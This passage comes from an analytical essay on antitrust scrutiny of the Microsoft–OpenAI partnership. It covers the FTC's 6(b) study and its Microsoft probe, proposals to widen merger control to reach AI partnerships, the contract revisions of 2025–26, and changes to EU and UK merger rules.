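The FTC opened its inquiry in January 2024. *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft's OpenAI partnership* (O'Brien, 2024) described it as an investigation into the relationships between leading AI start-ups and their backers. It was a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order companies to hand over information about how they do business. The FTC was not deciding whether to block or undo a deal. It sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, covering three partnerships.

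The FTC (2025) published its staff's report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The staff found that the cloud companies had significant equity and revenue-sharing rights in the developers, along with consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied by deal. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The investor therefore gets much of its cash back as sales, and the developer builds its systems around a service that is expensive to leave.

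The staff also found that the investors could see sensitive information that might not be available to others, including methods of developing models, joint work on chip design, the developers' finances, and figures on their customers' usage and revenue. This went beyond the privileged access to models that von Thun had written about in October 2023. A cloud company that sells its own AI products could learn which of its partner's products were selling and who was buying them. These findings cover the three partnerships together, so they do not establish that Microsoft had all of these rights over OpenAI. The FTC described the effects on competition as potential and as areas to watch.

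All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, each issued a statement concurring in part and dissenting in part, and each joined the other's. Because both had voted to publish, their dissents concerned the report's contents.

Ferguson became chair soon afterwards and inherited a different kind of inquiry. In November 2024, Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported that the agency had opened an investigation into Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and other businesses. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025), in *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*, reported that the investigation was continuing under Ferguson. About a third of the questions in the FTC's demand to Microsoft were about AI. The agency was also looking at whether Microsoft had structured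 the OpenAI deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation, which is very close to what von Thun suspected.

The FTC was also concerned that Microsoft had cut funding for its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. This is the reverse killer acquisition that the civil society groups had described to the CMA, and the funding cuts are better evidence of it than the retirement of Cortana. Nylen and colleagues report that Microsoft did pull back from developing the technology itself, but also that its projects had been scattered across several divisions and had disappointed Nadella. If those projects were failing anyway, competition lost less when Microsoft dropped them. The episode still fits von Thun's description of an insurance policy rather well.

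By early 2026 the FTC had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The demands focused on whether Microsoft makes its software harder to use on other clouds and how it bundles AI with products such as Office. The agency may still be pursuing its questions about OpenAI, since Microsoft's rivals would be the wrong people to ask about how Microsoft structured the deal.

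The FTC was still gathering information when Feiner (2026) described its demands in more detail in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*. By then the agency had only two commissioners, both Republicans, who could end the case without bringing a complaint.

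## Should merger law be changed to reach such partnerships?

Von Thun wanted the authorities to use their existing powers first, and governments to change the law only where those powers fell short. His most detailed proposals date from October 2024, when the Commission had closed its merger inquiry and the CMA's was still open. Governments "already have many of the tools they need", he said in the Open Markets Institute's announcement. Von Thun and his institute colleague Daniel Hanley reviewed those tools and their gaps in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), which the Mozilla Foundation supported.

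The two men wrote that AI partnerships "can be tantamount to de facto mergers" and that authorities should care little whether a formal merger had taken place. As evidence, they described Microsoft's equity stake in OpenAI as close to 50%, but the 49% in the contracts was a share of profits that carried no voting rights. Their proposals do not depend on that figure.

### The proposals

The EU's requirement of decisive influence was the most obvious gap. Von Thun and Hanley suggested revising the Merger Regulation so that material influence would be enough to trigger a review, as it is in the UK. To keep the change proportionate, the EU could apply it only to certain sectors or activities.

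They also wanted authorities to look at more kinds of evidence when deciding whether one firm has influence over another. Authorities would still consider shares, votes, intellectual property and physical assets, but they would also consider large transfers of data, the hiring of most of a company's staff, and requirements or incentives to use a particular technology. OpenAI's commitment to Azure was such a requirement. The CMA already considers dependence on a supplier, so this change would matter more in other countries.

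A dominant firm can also buy many small companies, none of them big enough to attract a review. Von Thun and Hanley's model for dealing with these "creeping acquisitions" was Australia, which was about to let its regulator consider them together. When a review found harm, they preferred blocking the deal or forcing a sale of assets to accepting promises about future conduct, such as those Google made to win approval for buying the fitness-tracker company Fitbit. They considered such promises hard to design, hard to monitor and quick to go out of date.

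Some of their ideas would avoid the question of control. In its summary of the proposals, the Open Markets Institute called on governments to break up existing exclusive agreements, make dominant firms offer computing power on fair terms, and apply structural separation, which bars a company from owning two businesses when one depends on the other, such as a cloud service and a model developer. Under such a rule, nobody would have to prove how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI. Separation would be a much bigger step than revising a merger test, because it could also prevent Google from building its own models on its own cloud.

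### What stopped the other reviews

In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and agreed to pay the start-up $650 million. Von Thun and Hanley report that the European Commission concluded this was a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. But the deal fell below the EU's size thresholds, and a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice kept member states from referring it to the Commission. The UK's CMA also treated the hiring as a merger, and cleared it that September.

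Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside UK merger review because Anthropic's turnover there was too low. Microsoft's much smaller investment in Mistral AI, a French developer, fell outside it because the CMA decided in May 2024 that Microsoft had not gained even material influence over the company.

These cases count against centring reform on the control test. The Commission found that the Inflection deal was a merger under its existing test, but the deal was too small for it to review. Size also decided the Anthropic case, and the Mistral deal would have escaped review even under the lower test that von Thun and Hanley wanted for the EU.

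A test requiring less influence might even have made Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harder to review, because an investor meets such a test earlier, when the start-up is likely to be smaller. Germany already has a lower test, and under it the Bundeskartellamt dated Microsoft's influence to a time when OpenAI was too small in Germany for review. With the same test, the Commission would probably have chosen a similar date and found that OpenAI had hardly any European sales then.

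A lower test therefore needs to be paired with a power to review a partnership again when an investor puts in much more money, even if its influence stays at the same level. Australia's creeping acquisitions power comes closest among the proposals, although it covers one buyer making many purchases. A threshold based on the buyer's size would also help. Von Thun and Hanley noted that the UK was introducing one but did not propose it for the EU.

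The EU's present test is also more flexible than it looks. An older Commission notice, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, accepts that economic dependence can amount to control in exceptional cases, such as when a very important long-term supply contract or supplier credit is combined with structural links between the firms. This fairly describes OpenAI's position in 2023. An authority also does not need to show that the investor has used its influence, only that it could. The Commission could therefore have reached a different conclusion about OpenAI.

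### Would a wider test catch ordinary investors?

Venture capital funds commonly take a 20% stake in a start-up and a seat on its board. Under a material influence test, a fund may need a lawyer to tell it whether such a deal is a merger. The law firm Willkie notes that investors often cannot rule out a CMA review, even when they expect no meaningful say in how the company is run.

Von Thun and Hanley responded by proposing to limit the wider test to certain sectors. That would spare most of the economy but not AI start-ups, which need outside money most. A better reply is that reviewing a deal does not mean blocking it. They mention Amazon's purchase of 16% of the food delivery company Deliveroo, which the CMA investigated and approved in 2020.

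Deliveroo is an awkward example for both sides, though. The CMA allowed Amazon's investment, but more than a year after the companies had announced it. A start-up with nine months of cash left could not wait that long, and Deliveroo told the CMA during the review that it would fail without the money.

The European Commission (2014) wanted to bring non-controlling minority stakes under merger control through a "targeted transparency system". Companies would have told it about certain stakes in competitors, suppliers or customers, and it would have chosen which ones to examine. A fund with no business of its own in the market usually wouldn't have had to report its stakes, but a cloud company investing in one of its largest customers would have. The EU never adopted this system, but it would suit the AI partnerships better than a general move to a material influence test, because it is based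 on the relationship between the two businesses.

### The partnership since October 2025

While lawyers argued about these tests, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contracts twice. They did so first on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft exchanged its capped claim on profits for about 27% of the new company. OpenAI (2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion, or ten times what Microsoft had invested. Without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%.

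Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and run them on other clouds, but anything it sold through its API stayed exclusive to Azure.

That exclusivity lasted six more months. Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that during that time Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It also describes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. So the exclusive terms still limited OpenAI more than a year after the CMA had found it less dependent on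 Microsoft.

Microsoft and OpenAI further loosened their partnership on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft has stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft is still the primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear on Azure first. It also kept its 27% stake, The Next Web reported in *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

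Later events make it harder to argue that Microsoft had lasting control over OpenAI. By early 2026, their contract, which was supposed to run until 2030, had lost its main exclusive terms, and OpenAI had taken money from Microsoft's biggest competitor. If Microsoft could have determined OpenAI's policy, it is hard to see why it would have allowed this.

There are two reasons for caution. An authority has to judge a deal on what it can see at the time, and in 2023 an exclusive contract of about eight years looked lasting enough. OpenAI also had to give Microsoft a great deal, including the stock, the Azure orders and the longer licence, in return for concessions on the old terms. That fits the CMA's finding of strong influence short of control.

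Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That is more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising. With that much revenue at stake, Microsoft has to be careful about pressuring OpenAI, but it also has more reason to want influence over what OpenAI does.

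### The trouble with forecasts

Stopping a deal early requires predicting its harm, and the prediction may be wrong. Von Thun and Hanley made two predictions that can be checked against later events. They wrote that OpenAI had "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively with Microsoft" if doing so put Microsoft's support at risk, and they expected Microsoft to be reluctant to build its own frontier models.

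OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT Enterprise to Microsoft's customers when they wrote this. The forecast about Microsoft held up longer, but by October 2026 the company had overcome any reluctance it once felt. That month its AI chief told staff that Microsoft had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*.

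But Microsoft had not always been free to compete. When OpenAI listed changes to the partnership in October 2025, it said that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that the earlier terms had restricted this in some way. They did not ban Microsoft from building models, since it had been releasing its small Phi models for years. Still, a contract that limits how far one of the richest companies in the world may pursue its partner's main technology is close to what von Thun feared. Microsoft released its new model a year after the restriction ended, so the model is poor evidence that the original terms were harmless.

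Waiting for proof has its own cost, because the time limits in merger law keep running, as they did in London.

### Rules on agreements

Like the civil society groups before them, von Thun and Hanley pointed to Article 101. They listed it and its British and American counterparts as ways to investigate and possibly unwind partnerships without new legislation. Its advantages are that the authority does not have to prove control or act within months of the deal, and can strike out an exclusive clause while leaving the investment in place. Leaving the investment in place also addresses much of the worry about cutting off money for start-ups.

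This was the better tool for the 2023 terms, because Azure's exclusivity, the exclusive licence and the limits on pursuing AGI were all contract terms, and an authority could have examined each for its effect on competition. Vestager's questions about exclusivity suggested this approach, but the companies themselves dropped most of the exclusive terms almost two years later.

Article 101 is less useful against ownership. Microsoft profits when OpenAI does well, so it has a reason to compete with OpenAI a little less fiercely, even if no contract term requires it. The European Commission argued in its 2014 paper that the rules on agreements and on abuse of dominance may not deal well with harmful minority stakes. This limit matters more now that most of the exclusive terms have gone, because the 27% stake is the larger part of what is left.

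US law has less of a gap here. Von Thun and Hanley explain that Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, covers partial acquisitions under the same standard as full ones. The government therefore doesn't need to show that the investor has control. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied the section to the chemical company du Pont, which had bought 23% of General Motors about four decades earlier and also supplied it with paint and fabrics. The FTC could bring a similar case over a stake like Microsoft's if it could show that competition was likely to suffer. The wording of the statute is less of an obstacle than the need for evidence and the willingness to bring a case.

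### Where the law has moved

The EU has changed how it assesses mergers but not which deals count as mergers. The Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026 for deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They give the Commission's first detailed guidance on killer acquisitions and contain an "innovation shield" for unproblematic mergers involving start-ups and research projects. The law firm Jones Day, in *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines* (2026), expected the Commission to apply the shield cautiously when the buyer is dominant or controls an ecosystem.

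The guidelines reflect some of von Thun's concerns but do not make the change he asked for. They explain how the Commission assesses mergers under the Merger Regulation (European Commission, 2026). The requirement of decisive influence is in the regulation itself, so only legislators can change it. An investment on Microsoft's 2023 terms would probably still fail to meet that requirement, which is the first stage of the assessment.

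Minority stakes could matter in a later deal, however. Jones Day reports that the draft set out a framework for assessing whether non-controlling shareholdings could cause harm. If Microsoft bought another AI developer, the Commission could consider whether Microsoft's stake in OpenAI made that purchase more harmful, but the stake would only be part of the background to its review of the purchase.

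The UK is moving away from von Thun's position. The government's plan for closed lists of criteria would narrow the circumstances in which the CMA can claim jurisdiction, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime*. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) gives the case for the plan, which is that the present tests have let the CMA intervene in deals that the companies could legitimately have expected to be outside its jurisdiction.

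Closed lists could cover AI partnerships. Parliament could add dependence on a supplier's computing, mass hiring and transfers of data to the list for material influence, and investors would then know which factors counted. But the CMA could no longer consider anything the list left out, and the AI companies have already changed the form of their deals several times. A list written in 2019 would probably not have included a company hiring most of a start-up's staff without buying the start-up itself.
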